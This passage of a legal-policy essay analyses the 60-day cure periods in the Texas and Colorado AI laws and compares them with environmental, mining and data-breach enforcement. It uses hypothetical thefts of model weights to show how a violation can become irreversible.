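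| | Easy public access | Websites that host copies | As long as they keep removing new uploads |
| Published weights | The decision to publish | The developer | Until the first download |
| | A flaw in the model | Users who install a corrected version | At any time, but only for those users |
| Unauthorized access to a hosted model | The access | The provider | At any time, once it finds the intruder |
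| Later attacks that use any of these models | Some of the future damage | Software makers and other defenders | Until attackers use the flaw |

A 60-day cure period suits none of these cases well. It is much longer than a provider needs to block an intruder, and it does not help recover weights that have already spread. After a theft, the useful step left to a developer is to warn the people who can still protect themselves. If its model is five months ahead of anything free to download, software makers have five months to prepare if the developer warns them on the first day, and three if it waits until the sixtieth.

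## Texas and Colorado: sixty days to cure an AI violation

Texas and Colorado have each passed an AI law with a 60-day right to cure. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Texas act departs significantly from the comprehensive bill that legislators first introduced in 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Neither law deals with leaked model weights or the release of dangerous models, which other states cover in laws for frontier developers. The two laws differ on who decides whether an AI violation can still be cured.

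### What the Texas act forbids

For private companies, the Texas act mostly bans a few intentional wrongs. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to get people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It may not use AI to discriminate intentionally, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. It also may not develop or distribute a system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes. Other rules apply to government agencies, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

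The intent requirement leaves out most accidents. The developer with the poorly protected server did not intend to encourage crime, so it would not violate the act if its model weights were stolen. A company that publishes a model with strong hacking skills would not violate the act either, unless the state can prove that the company meant to encourage attacks. Before a dangerous system is deployed, when it is easiest to stop, the attorney general can ask a court only for an injunction, not a penalty.

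An intent requirement also fits badly with the usual reason for a cure period, which is that companies need time to understand a new law. A warning letter suits a clinic that forgot to tell patients about its diagnostic software, but a company that built a system solely to make child pornography did not do so because it misunderstood the law. The best argument for giving even that company 60 days is that the attorney general may be wrong about its intent, and an innocent company would rather explain itself in a letter than in a lawsuit.

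### How the sixty days work

Enforcement usually starts with a complaint through the attorney general's website. After a single complaint, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information, without reasonable suspicion, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out. The attorney general can ask for descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards.

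An attorney general who concludes that a company has violated the act must notify it in writing and name the provisions. No lawsuit can follow before the 60th day. No lawsuit can follow at all if, before that day, the company cures the violation and sends a written statement that it has

- cured the alleged violation,
- provided documents that show how it did so, and
- changed its internal policies where necessary to reasonably prevent further violations.

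A company that does not cure owes a civil penalty.

| What the court finds | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A curable violation, or a breach of the written statement | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| An uncurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| A continued violation | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

State agencies can also suspend or revoke a violator's professional license, or add up to $100,000, if the attorney general recommends it.

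The Texas right to cure does not cover every violation (see the second row). If a court finds a violation uncurable, the company owes the penalty even if it returned to full compliance the day after the notice. This gives the company some reason to take care beforehand.

The attorney general must still wait 60 days before suing over a violation that cannot be cured, because the waiting rule has no exceptions, even for emergencies. The rule covers any "action", including a request for an injunction. If an app is producing sexual images of schoolchildren on the day of the notice, the attorney general would have to rely on another law to stop it in court during those 60 days. Defendants, by contrast, can ask for an expedited hearing once the state has sued.

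The penalties are small for a large developer. Even if the act covered stolen weights and a theft led to a single $200,000 penalty, the $5 million safeguard in the earlier example would reduce the developer's expected penalties by only $4,000 a year.

### A deepfake company that stops

Suppose a company earns $50,000 a month from an app whose only function is to turn ordinary photos of real women into nude images. After a year, a victim complains and the attorney general sends the company a notice. On day 59, the company withdraws the app, sends records of the withdrawal and adopts a policy against selling anything similar. Has it cured the violation?

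The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* does not define "cure" in its enforcement chapter or its general definitions. The company would argue that it has cured the violation because the notice accused it of distributing a forbidden system and it no longer distributes one. The written statement supports this reading, since it deals with the repair and with future violations. It does not require the company to track down the images, help the women or give up its earnings. Lord Reid's reading of "remedy", under which putting matters right for the future is enough, would lead to the same result.

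The state would answer that some violations must be uncurable, because the legislature set a much higher penalty for them. A company can stop almost any violation, so if stopping were always a cure, the higher penalty would apply to almost nobody. If any violation is uncurable, this one is a strong candidate, because users have saved and posted images that the company cannot get back. If customers downloaded the model, they can also keep making new images.

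The state has the better argument, but a court may never hear it. An attorney general who accepts the company's statement will not sue, and the act gives the women no private right of action. Legislators could have settled the point in one sentence, as California's did by stating that security repairs made after a data breach do not cure that breach.

If withdrawal counts as a cure, the company keeps about $700,000 from fourteen months of sales and owes no penalty. If a court finds one uncurable violation, the company owes at most $200,000 and still keeps about $500,000. Daily penalties could wipe that out, since even the minimum of $2,000 a day adds up to $730,000 over a year. But the act leaves open whether a violation can "continue" before the notice arrives. It also leaves open whether each sale is a separate violation. If each sale is, the minimum penalty for uncurable violations involving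 1,000 customers would be $80 million. A company that reads the act before launching such an app could therefore reasonably expect anything from no penalty to one large enough to bankrupt it.

The company's staff may have more to fear from criminal law. The ban applies to images that already violate the Texas Penal Code, and a prosecutor can bring charges without sending a cure notice first.

Texas's AI act bans systems built with the "sole intent" of making sexual deepfakes, which excludes most tools that people use to make them because those tools have other uses. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Texas had taken no action against Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok drew criticism for letting users make deepfake pornography from photos, including photos of children. To use this ban, Texas would have to show that making such images was Grok's only purpose.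 The act also protects a company from liability when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way.

### Defenses for companies that find their own violations

The Texas act contains a safe harbor as well as a right to cure. A court may not find a company liable if the company discovers the violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses;
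- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework.

The act names one such framework, the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards. A company that follows the profile has a defense only if it also discovered the violation through its internal review.

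A defense like this makes sense because companies otherwise have a reason not to test their systems, since testing creates evidence that the state could use against them. Testing can also reveal a problem before release, when a cure is still possible, so a well-written testing defense could do more to prevent irreversible harm than a cure period.

The Texas version sets no deadline for the discovery and does not require the company to fix or report what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation in testing and left the system online. The clause on feedback is even wider, because an angry email from a victim counts as feedback from a person who believes a violation has occurred. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, since otherwise a company could escape liability for almost any violation someone had complained to it about.

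The testing defense also seems to help few companies. A company that built a system to cause harm has nothing to discover by testing it, and one that causes harm by accident has usually not violated the act, which presumes reasonable care anyway. The defense might still help, for example, a large company whose managers learn from a test what one of their teams had intended.

### What Texas has used instead

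On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists two counts, one under the state's deceptive trade practices law and one under a children's online safety law. Neither count relies on the AI act, although Texas accuses ChatGPT of promoting self-harm and the act has a ban on that subject.

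Texas had good reason to sue OpenAI under its deception law rather than its AI act, which would have required the state to give OpenAI 60 days to cure and then prove that the company intended to encourage self-harm. The state can now argue that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The deception law's penalties of up to $10,000 per violation are close to the AI act's penalties for a curable violation. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the state also wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. If the court agreed, the expert could block a dangerous model before anyone used it, which no official can do under the AI act.

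No lawsuit under the AI act itself appears to have come to light in its first eleven months. The attorney general may still have used the act, because a company that received a notice and cured in time would never appear in court, and the act does not require the attorney general to publish the number of notices. Enforcement may increase. The state's new attorney general and governor have promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

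### Colorado's version

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring AI developers and large businesses to take reasonable steps against discrimination and conduct regular risk assessments. Before it took effect, Senate Bill 26-189 replaced it with a much narrower act, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The new act covers software that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. A business must tell people in advance that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain what part the software played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Developers must give their business customers documents on the software's known risks and limitations.

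The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to send a notice and wait 60 days only "if a cure is deemed possible by the attorney general". The attorney general can also refuse a cure period to a company that knowingly or repeatedly violated the act. Like Texas, Colorado does not define "cure".

| | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Intentional misuse of AI | Missing notices, explanations and human review |
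| Who first decides whether a violation is curable | A court, after the 60 days | The attorney general, before any notice |
| Violations that need no cure period | None | Uncurable, knowing or repeated ones |
| Private right of action under the act | None | None |
| End of the right to cure | No end date | January 1, 2030 |
| Reports on cures | Not required | Required from January 2028 |

The Colorado clause could apply to an employer whose software rejects a job applicant without explanation. If the job is still open, the employer can explain the decision, let a person review it and perhaps hire her after all. If someone else has already started, a late explanation brings the employer into compliance but does not get her the job. The attorney general could decide that no cure is possible and sue at once. The applicant cannot sue under the act, but if the software discriminated against her,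 she can still use Colorado's older anti-discrimination law without waiting for the cure period to end.

Colorado also lets courts treat a cure within 60 days as a reason to lower the penalty for a violation discovered during an enforcement action. A company that expects only a lower penalty still has some reason to avoid the violation, which it would almost entirely lack if it expected complete forgiveness.

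### The dispute over an end date

A working group appointed by Governor Jared Polis wrote the first version of the new act, and press accounts disagree about whether it included a right to cure. The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the group left it out. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days to cure.

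As Newsline reported, the AI Policy Working Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), gave companies 90 days to cure a violation and set no end date for that right. The draft already made exceptions for knowing and repeated violations, but it did not let the attorney general skip the notice when a cure was impossible. It was tougher in one respect, because unlike the final act, it expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction against future violations even after a cure.

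Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, compared the draft's right to cure to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He argued that the new act required little more than disclosure and that companies building this technology should know by 2030 whether they are making the required disclosures.

Adam Burrows of the venture capital firm Range Ventures objected to the end date. He told reporters that a start-up founded a couple of years from now may not know which disclosures apply to it and should have the same right as any other business. A company founded in 2031 will be as inexperienced as one founded in 2027, but it will be able to read several years of rules, guidance and earlier cases that the older company could not. After 2029 a start-up will lose only the right to insist on a warning letter, which the attorney general will still be free to send.

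Industry has a stronger case for leniency in the first few months. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on August 11, 2026, and took comments until October 26, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. That leaves companies little time to study the final rules before January 1. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replies in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind the office later and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

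Crenshaw also wants the rules to treat violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only if they are systemic or if the company leaves them uncorrected. That would protect an employer who made one honest mistake, but it might also protect one who deliberately broke the law once. This may not matter much when the violation is a missing notice. But if legislators copied the same wording into a law on model weights, a developer could deliberately publish a dangerous model once and still claim the 60 days to cure the violation.

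The first notices may arrive later than January. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law, and in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law or any amendment to it. The order lasts until the attorney general has finished the rules and the court has ruled in xAI's case, according to *SB 26-189*, a cost estimate for the legislature (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026).

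### Who will send the notices

The Colorado legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the new act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional staff post. Armstrong and Vivek explain that this pays for a part-time lawyer to consult the public and write the rules in the 2026–27 budget year. The extra funding ends the following year, and the office will then review AI complaints alongside others about deceptive business practices, as far as its existing staff allows. The estimate is based on the assumption that companies will obey the law and few new cases will reach the courts.

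With so few people, the office will probably prefer cure letters to lawsuits and send even those rarely. An employer who expects no letter for years can put off writing the required notices and explanations. If the office does act, the employer has 60 days to write them and owes nothing for the applicants it has already rejected without explanation, unless the attorney general considers a cure impossible or can show that the employer broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. Without the chance to cure, penalties of up to $20,000 per violation would add up quickly for a business that makes thousands of such decisions.

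### What state privacy laws suggest

State privacy laws have a longer record with cure periods. Bloomberg Law counted five states (Delaware, Minnesota, Montana, New Hampshire and Oregon) whose mandatory cure periods were set to expire between October 1, 2025, and January 31, 2026. Connecticut's had ended a year earlier. The states meant these periods to help businesses adjust to a new law. The right to cure lasted one year in New Hampshire and eighteen months in Connecticut. Under Colorado's AI act it lasts three years, and under the Texas act it is permanent.

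Most companies that received cure letters in Connecticut, New Jersey and California acted on them. That supports sending letters, but an attorney general can send them without a law that requires a letter before a lawsuit. The figures from those states don't show how many companies broke the law again after a cure.

TicketNetwork told Connecticut about repairs it had not made, so regulators have reason to check what companies report. Texas addresses this problem by requiring supporting documents. The Colorado working group's draft required a written description of the cure, but the final act does not.

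The experience with privacy letters probably applies better to Colorado's AI act than to Texas's. An official can check whether a job site tells applicants about the software, much as Connecticut's lawyers read privacy notices from their desks. An official can find a deepfake app just as easily, but the company cannot cure the harm by correcting a page.

Colorado at least requires its attorney general to report each year, starting in January 2028, how many lawsuits the office filed, how many cure periods it offered, how many companies missed them, and in how many cases it thought no cure was possible. But this duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure, and both expire on January 1, 2030. Unless legislators extend the subsection, the attorney general has to deliver only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029. The reports do not have to include how many companies violated the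 act again after a cure, which legislators would need to know before deciding whether to renew the right.

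## Pollution and mining law: when the notice period is waived

Texas makes its attorney general wait 60 days before suing over any violation of its AI act, even in an emergency. American environmental laws from the 1970s contain similar waiting periods, but Congress waived them for some of the most dangerous cases. Since then, courts have worked out what a notice period is for, and economists have measured the effects of warnings and fines.

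### Sixty days to stop polluting

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bars factories and other sites from discharging pollutants into American waters without permission, usually a permit that limits how much they may release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforce those limits. If they don't, the *Citizen suits* section of the U.S. Code lets anyone whose interests the pollution may harm sue the polluter in federal court. The court can order the polluter to stop and can impose civil penalties, which go to the U.S. Treasury.

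Before suing, the citizen has to notify the polluter, the state and the EPA, then wait 60 days. The wait gives the polluter time to comply and officials time to take over. If the EPA or the state sues to make the polluter comply and pursues the case diligently, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit.

The 60-day wait applies only to citizens, who are one of several enforcers. The EPA can act against a spill on the day it learns of it. In the Texas AI act, by contrast, the 60-day wait applies to the official on whom enforcement of the whole act depends.

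Congress also made exceptions that let a citizen sue "immediately after such notification" over a violation of the standards for toxic pollutants or for new sources, meaning newly built plants. Toxic pollutants can do lasting damage in small amounts, so two more months of discharge may do a lot of harm. The owner of a new plant has a weaker claim to extra time than the owner of an old one, because a new plant can be designed to meet the standard before it opens.

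The exception for new plants has proved narrow. Crowell & Moring's *Citizen Suit Watch* describes a 2013 case in which an environmental group relied only on the new-source standards to sue a mining company that held a permit. A federal appeals court held that the group still had to wait 60 days.

The *Citizen suits* section of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which covers solid and hazardous waste, sets the same 60-day wait but waives it for violations of the hazardous waste rules. A landfill's neighbor therefore has to wait before suing over ordinary garbage, but can sue without waiting if the owner handles hazardous waste illegally.

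Both laws make their exceptions by category. A citizen doesn't have to prove that a particular discharge will cause permanent harm, and a company can tell in advance which of its duties have no waiting period. The results can be unfair, since a minor breach of the hazardous waste rules is exempt from the wait and a huge spill of an ordinary pollutant is not. An AI law could do the same by listing duties that never have a cure period, such as protecting model weights. That would avoid much of the argument over what counts as an uncurable violation, which Texas and Colorado left undefined.

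### Damage during the wait

The owners of a dairy farm in Oregon believed the county landfill next door was breaking the federal waste rules. They sent the county a notice in April 1981 and sued a year later. Their lawyer knew about the duty to also notify the state and the EPA but overlooked it until the county objected. The trial judge let the case continue, found that the county had violated the law and ordered it to fix the problem. In *Hallstrom et ux. v. Tillamook County* (1989), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the judge should have dismissed the case, which had by then taken up nearly four years of the trial court's time.

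The farmers warned that a violator could use the 60 days to finish whatever the citizen wanted to stop. In their example from Rhode Island, the Army Corps of Engineers had awarded a dredging contract before its opponents were allowed to sue. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that serious damage could occur during the wait, but answered that Congress had struck this balance knowingly and made exceptions where it wanted them. She also thought a notice would probably lead officials to step in before the damage became serious.

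That last point depends on an official who can go to court immediately, which the Texas attorney general cannot do under the AI act.

Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that a judge could pause a premature case for 60 days instead of dismissing it, which would give the violator and the officials just as much time. For emergencies, legislators could improve on this by letting the judge issue a temporary order during the pause. The company would still have 60 days to avoid a penalty, but it could not use that time to finish doing the harm.

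### A violation that is already over

Two years earlier, Marshall had written the majority opinion in a case about what happens when the violator complies before anyone sues. Gwaltney of Smithfield ran a meatpacking plant on the Pagan River in Virginia. Between 1981 and 1984 it broke its permit's limits on nitrogen 87 times, on chlorine 34 times and on fecal bacteria 31 times. It installed new equipment, and its last reported violation occurred on May 15, 1984. Two environmental groups had sent notice in February but did not sue until June.

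In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that citizens cannot sue over violations that lie wholly in the past. They have to allege in good faith that the polluter is still violating its permit, continuously or from time to time. One of Justice Marshall's main reasons was that the notice period is meant to let the violator comply and so make the suit unnecessary. If citizens could sue over violations that had already ended, he wrote, the notice would have no point.

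Suppose Congress included the same citizen suit provision in a law requiring AI developers to secure their model weights. On March 1, thieves copy the weights from the poorly protected server in the earlier example, and the developer secures the server by March 20. The thieves then use the model to attack a hospital, which sends a notice in April and sues in June. Under Gwaltney, the court would probably dismiss the case, even though the stolen copy still exists, because the developer is no longer breaking its duty to secure the server and is unlikely to do so again.

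The developer in this example didn't need the 60 days because it was back in compliance before the notice arrived. The rule gives it a strong reason to lock the server quickly after a theft, but the citizen suit gives it no additional reason to lock it in February.

The hospital could still cite a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that "a good or lucky day is not a state of compliance." In his view, a company remains in violation until it has clearly removed the cause. If the thieves got in with a contractor's password and the developer only changed that password, the hospital could argue that the underlying weakness remained. Once the developer had fixed the weakness too, this argument would no longer help the hospital.

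*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a later case, helps the hospital even less. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that civil penalties can benefit people threatened by pollution, because penalties deter further violations. That reasoning covers plaintiffs who are suffering from illegal conduct still under way when they sue.

Under Gwaltney, the EPA can still seek penalties for past pollution. Marshall left that decision to the agency because it might agree to forgo a penalty if the polluter installs expensive equipment that the law doesn't require, and a citizen suit years later would upset the bargain. Heyes and Rickman describe this kind of trade. Barring citizen suits over a completed AI leak would therefore be tolerable if a public official could still punish the developer. But combining that bar with a Texas-style right to cure could leave nobody able to do so.

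### When the danger outlasts the act

Congress wrote a different rule for waste, because buried chemicals can poison a well long after the dumping has stopped. Since 1984, citizens have been able to sue anyone who "has contributed or who is contributing" to the handling of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. A company that buried drums of solvent years ago cannot defend itself by showing that it has stopped. The court can order it to do whatever is necessary to address the danger.

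Stolen model weights are more like buried drums than a meatpacker's wastewater. Under a similar rule, the hospital could sue for as long as the stolen model might still endanger people. The remedy would be weaker, because a court can order a company to dig up drums but not to collect copies from unknown thieves. The court could still order the developer to warn software makers or help them repair the flaws the model can exploit.

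The waiting period would need to be shorter, though. These suits have a 90-day wait unless they involve a violation of the hazardous waste rules. A wait that long could use up more than half of a stolen model's lead over models that are free to download.

### Two speeds for coal mines

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 separates urgent cases from ordinary ones before any penalty or lawsuit. Under *Enforcement*, a section of the U.S. Code, a federal inspector who finds an ordinary violation at a coal mine sends the operator a notice with a reasonable deadline for correcting it, initially no more than 90 days away. An inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public, or significant and imminent harm to land, air or water, must order the operator to stop at once.

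The order can cover the whole mine or only the dangerous part. If stopping work is not enough, the government must also require further steps. For example, an unsafe dam holding back mine waste stays unsafe after the digging stops, so the operator may have to drain it. A dangerous condition is enough for an order, even if the inspector finds no violation.

The Secretary of the Interior or an authorized representative, who in practice can be the inspector at the mine, makes the decision. It must be based on a federal inspection, but the inspector may act before any harm occurs if the condition "can reasonably be expected to cause" serious environmental harm soon. Many inspections begin with a tip. The federal government normally passes the tip to the state and gives it ten days to act, but skips this wait if the informant offers adequate proof that the danger is imminent and that the state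 has failed to deal with it. The informant can then accompany the inspector.

The Indiana Administrative Code's *"Significant, imminent environmental harm to land, air, or water resources" construed* defines harm as imminent if it is already happening or may reasonably be expected before the operator can correct the condition. The federal definition is similar, but uses the time an inspector would otherwise allow for the repair. This is a sensible way to decide whether to grant a cure period at all, because the safety of a 60-day wait depends on how soon something is likely to go wrong.

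Under another section of the U.S. Code, an operator who thinks the inspector is mistaken can ask the Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary must answer within five days. To get relief, the operator must show at a local hearing that it will probably win its case in the end, and the relief must not endanger the public. An order to stop mining also expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site. The operator therefore gets its hearing after the danger has stopped, whereas in Texas a company gets 60 days first.

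Even for ordinary violations, the 90 days are not a right to cure like the one in the AI laws, because an operator that corrects the problem can still be fined. Under *30 CFR Part 845*, regulators review every notice for a possible civil penalty. The U.S. Code makes a penalty optional for an ordinary violation and mandatory if the violation led to an order to stop, and it lists "irreparable harm to the environment" among the reasons for a larger penalty. An operator that misses the correction deadline must stop mining and owes at least $750 a day, before adjustments for inflation. Operators also post bonds to pay for restoring the land.

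| Law | Who has to wait | How long | Cases with no wait | If the violator complies in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | Citizens | 60 days | Toxic pollutants, some new plants | Citizens cannot sue, but the EPA can seek penalties |
| Waste act, lasting danger | Citizens | 90 days | Violations of hazardous waste rules | Citizens can sue if the danger remains |
| Mining act | Inspectors, before stopping a mine | Up to 90 days, with extensions | Imminent danger | Regulators can still impose a penalty |
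| Texas AI act | The attorney general | 60 days | None | The attorney general cannot sue |

The approach in mining law would work well for some AI cases. If an inspector found intruders copying model weights, the harm would plainly be imminent, and an order to disconnect the server would do little harm compared with the theft. Proposed federal emergency orders for AI would depend on similar judgments.

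The poorly protected server is a harder case. The chance of a theft is 3 percent a year, or about 0.7 percent over 90 days. Few inspectors would call that imminent, so the developer would probably get its 90 days, even though a theft would do $2 billion of damage. An imminence test works for a dam that is about to burst but tends to miss disasters that are unlikely in any given month. For those, an inspector should weigh the size of the loss as well as its likelihood.

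Evidence of an emergency is also harder to get at an AI company than at a mine, where an inspector can look at a crack in a dam. An AI inspector would need access logs, security tests and evaluations of what the model can do, and the company itself produces much of this evidence. The power to order an immediate stop is of little use if the inspector has to rely on the company to find out whether there is an emergency.

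### What fines and warnings did to polluters

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied how American pulp and paper mills responded to Clean Water Act enforcement. They combined the mills' monthly pollution reports with records of inspections, fines and non-monetary sanctions. In the year after a regulator imposed one additional fine, the share of reports showing a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state.

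Almost all of this effect came from the regulator's reputation. Other mills saw the fine, concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement, and took more care. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect on compliance from non-monetary sanctions.

Regulators don't choose at random when to impose a fine, so it is hard to be sure that the fine caused the whole improvement. The statistical analysis tries to separate the fine's effect from other causes, but it is not an experiment. The lack of a detectable effect from warning letters also doesn't prove that all of them are useless.

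Most companies that received Connecticut's privacy letters took steps to comply. Connecticut counted whether each recipient repaired its own web page, so its result can be consistent with that of Shimshack and Ward, who measured whether mills throughout a state obeyed the rules in the following year. A letter can get its recipient to comply without improving compliance across the state, because the recipient's competitors learn that they can wait for a letter of their own. Preventing irreversible harm depends on how companies behave before they hear from the regulator.

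Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer examined a gentler system in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA treats isolated violations mildly and reserves large fines for repeat offenders, which it may also designate as high-priority violators. The economists modeled when plant operators invest in pollution controls, then used enforcement data to estimate how much operators dislike investing, paying fines and being designated high-priority violators.

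In a simulation using this model, damage from pollution rose by 164 percent when the EPA stopped escalating its penalties but total fines stayed the same. The figure depends on the model's assumptions about how plants plan ahead. The result fits Harrington's theory of treating firms according to their records.

This is good evidence for leniency on a first violation, provided that the next one brings a harsher response. Colorado's exception for repeat offenders allows for that, but the Texas act has no equivalent.

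### The EPA's turn toward compliance first

The EPA has recently put more weight on compliance and less on punishment. On December 5, 2025, the acting head of its enforcement office sent staff a memo titled *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025). He told them to begin by asking how to achieve compliance most quickly and efficiently. He argued that long investigations and demands beyond what the law requires had sometimes delayed repairs while violations continued. He also told staff to offer technical help, keep companies informed throughout an inspection and encourage them to find and fix their own violations. The EPA's separate audit policy rewards companies for doing so.

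The memo also rescinded 2021 guidance that had encouraged settlements with extra monitoring and independent audits. Staff now need approval from the head of the office before they start negotiating over an outside audit. Until further guidance, settlements may not include supplemental environmental projects, in which a polluter pays for work that benefits the environment. If a company raises a concern about how a rule applies to it, staff must refer the matter for a decision at national level.

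A footnote in Pritzlaff's memo makes an exception, allowing immediate enforcement for emergencies that involve significant harm, for blatant or knowing and repeated violations, and for companies that keep inspectors out or withhold records. The memo is internal guidance and gives companies no legal rights, so a polluter cannot have a case dismissed because the EPA skipped a warning.

In *Trump EPA Preaches ‘Compliance First.’ Does That Mean Enforcement Last?* (Bogardus, 2025), former EPA officials say the agency had already put compliance first and warn that the new guidance could keep staff from using measures that stop repeat offenders. The research on paper mills gives their worry some support. If fines work mainly by convincing other companies that the regulator is serious, the EPA could settle each case faster and still have more violations. Pritzlaff does call firm and swift enforcement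 essential, but much will depend on how often his office approves it.

Citizens can sometimes sue when the EPA does not. A friendly letter from the agency is not a court action, so it does not by itself block a citizen suit after the 60-day notice period. Under Gwaltney, though, the suit can go ahead only if the pollution is continuing or likely to recur.

### From monthly discharges to rare AI events

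A paper mill measures its discharge and reports it every month. With 200 mills, a regulator gets 2,400 reports a year, so it soon notices if violations rise, and the mills soon notice if fines go up. Thefts of model weights are much rarer. If ten developers each face a 3 percent chance of a theft every year, there will be about three thefts per decade on average. If heavier fines persuaded all ten to cut the risk to 1 percent, the average would fall to about one. But even at 3 percent, about a fifth of decades would have one theft or none by chance, so the regulator could wait ten years and still not know whether its fines had worked.

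Like Harrington's two groups, escalation would work poorly for AI because the first theft may do most of the damage the law was meant to prevent.

The finding about reputation probably carries over better. The few frontier developers watch one another closely, so they would be unlikely to miss a large fine against one of them. They might react more strongly than the mills did. But the mills could expect regulators to check their reports every month, while a developer may expect nobody to look at its servers for years.

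Regulators can make AI safety enforcement more like water pollution enforcement by checking precautions instead of waiting for a disaster. An inspector can record several times a year whether a developer passed a security test, limited access to its weights or finished a risk assessment on time. For these failures, the studies of mills and power plants are a reasonable guide. A warning may be enough for the first lapse, and a fine that other developers hear about should follow the next. If the inspector finds that anyone on the internet can access the weights, the mining rule is the better model, and the server should go offline that day.

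## Private lawsuits over data breaches and biometric data in California and Illinois

California and Illinois let people sue companies over personal information that nobody can fully take back once it is lost. California gives the company a chance to cure the violation first, but since 2023, improving security after a data breach has not counted as a cure. The Illinois law, which covers fingerprints and other biometric data, has no cure period.

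### California's rule for data breaches

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020. State officials enforce most of it, but section 1798.150 gives victims of a data breach the right to sue. *Security breach litigation*, Kibby's review for the privacy association IAPP, found no such right in any other state's comprehensive privacy law.

California law, as published on FindLaw, lets a Californian sue if a company's poor security allowed someone to steal her unencrypted personal information. She can recover the greater of her actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $750 per incident, adjusted for inflation. Before claiming statutory damages, she must send the company written notice and wait 30 days. If the company "actually cures" the violation by then and promises in writing not to repeat it, she cannot claim statutory damages. She can still sue for money she has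 lost, and doesn't need to send notice first, but a victim whose data nobody has misused yet may have lost little or nothing.

At first, courts treated a security repair as a cure. After a breach at the trash company Waste Management, the plaintiffs argued that the company had cured nothing because their data were still in circulation. A federal judge in New York dismissed their claim in February 2022. She held that the act did not require a company to put victims "in the same position they would have been absent a breach", according to a passage quoted by the law firm Severson. The company only had to remedy its failure to maintain reasonable security. Lord Reid read "remedy" similarly.

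BakerHostetler's *If it's broke, just fix it* (2022) also cites a 2021 California ruling to the same effect. It advises companies that have had a breach to repair the weakness, adjust their security practices and answer any notice with a detailed letter. A company that followed this advice could avoid statutory damages by adopting, after the theft, security measures that the law had already required.

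In November 2020, California voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act, a ballot measure. It added a rule, effective January 1, 2023, that putting reasonable security in place after a breach "does not constitute a cure with respect to that breach."

California's rule that repairing security after a breach does not cure the breach is the clearest legal answer so far to whether a company can cure an irreversible harm by returning to compliance. The rule separates the duty to keep data secure, which a company can start obeying at any time, from the breach, which has already happened. Texas and Colorado let a court or an official decide which violations are curable, while a company in California knows before any theft that a later security repair will not shield it from statutory damages.

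The sentence does not rule out a real cure. If a bank emails a file of customer data to the wrong accountant, who deletes it unread, the bank could argue that it has cured the disclosure, which it could not do if it had only changed its passwords. A law on model weights could use the same wording, so that securing the server after a theft would not cure the theft, but recovering the only stolen copy might.

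The more victims a breach has, the more these lawsuits restore a company's incentive to prevent it. For the developer with the poorly protected server, a $5 million safeguard pays for itself if a theft would cost the developer $250 million. For a company facing the same choice, statutory damages would reach that amount with 2.5 million Californian victims at $100 each, or about 333,000 at $750 each.

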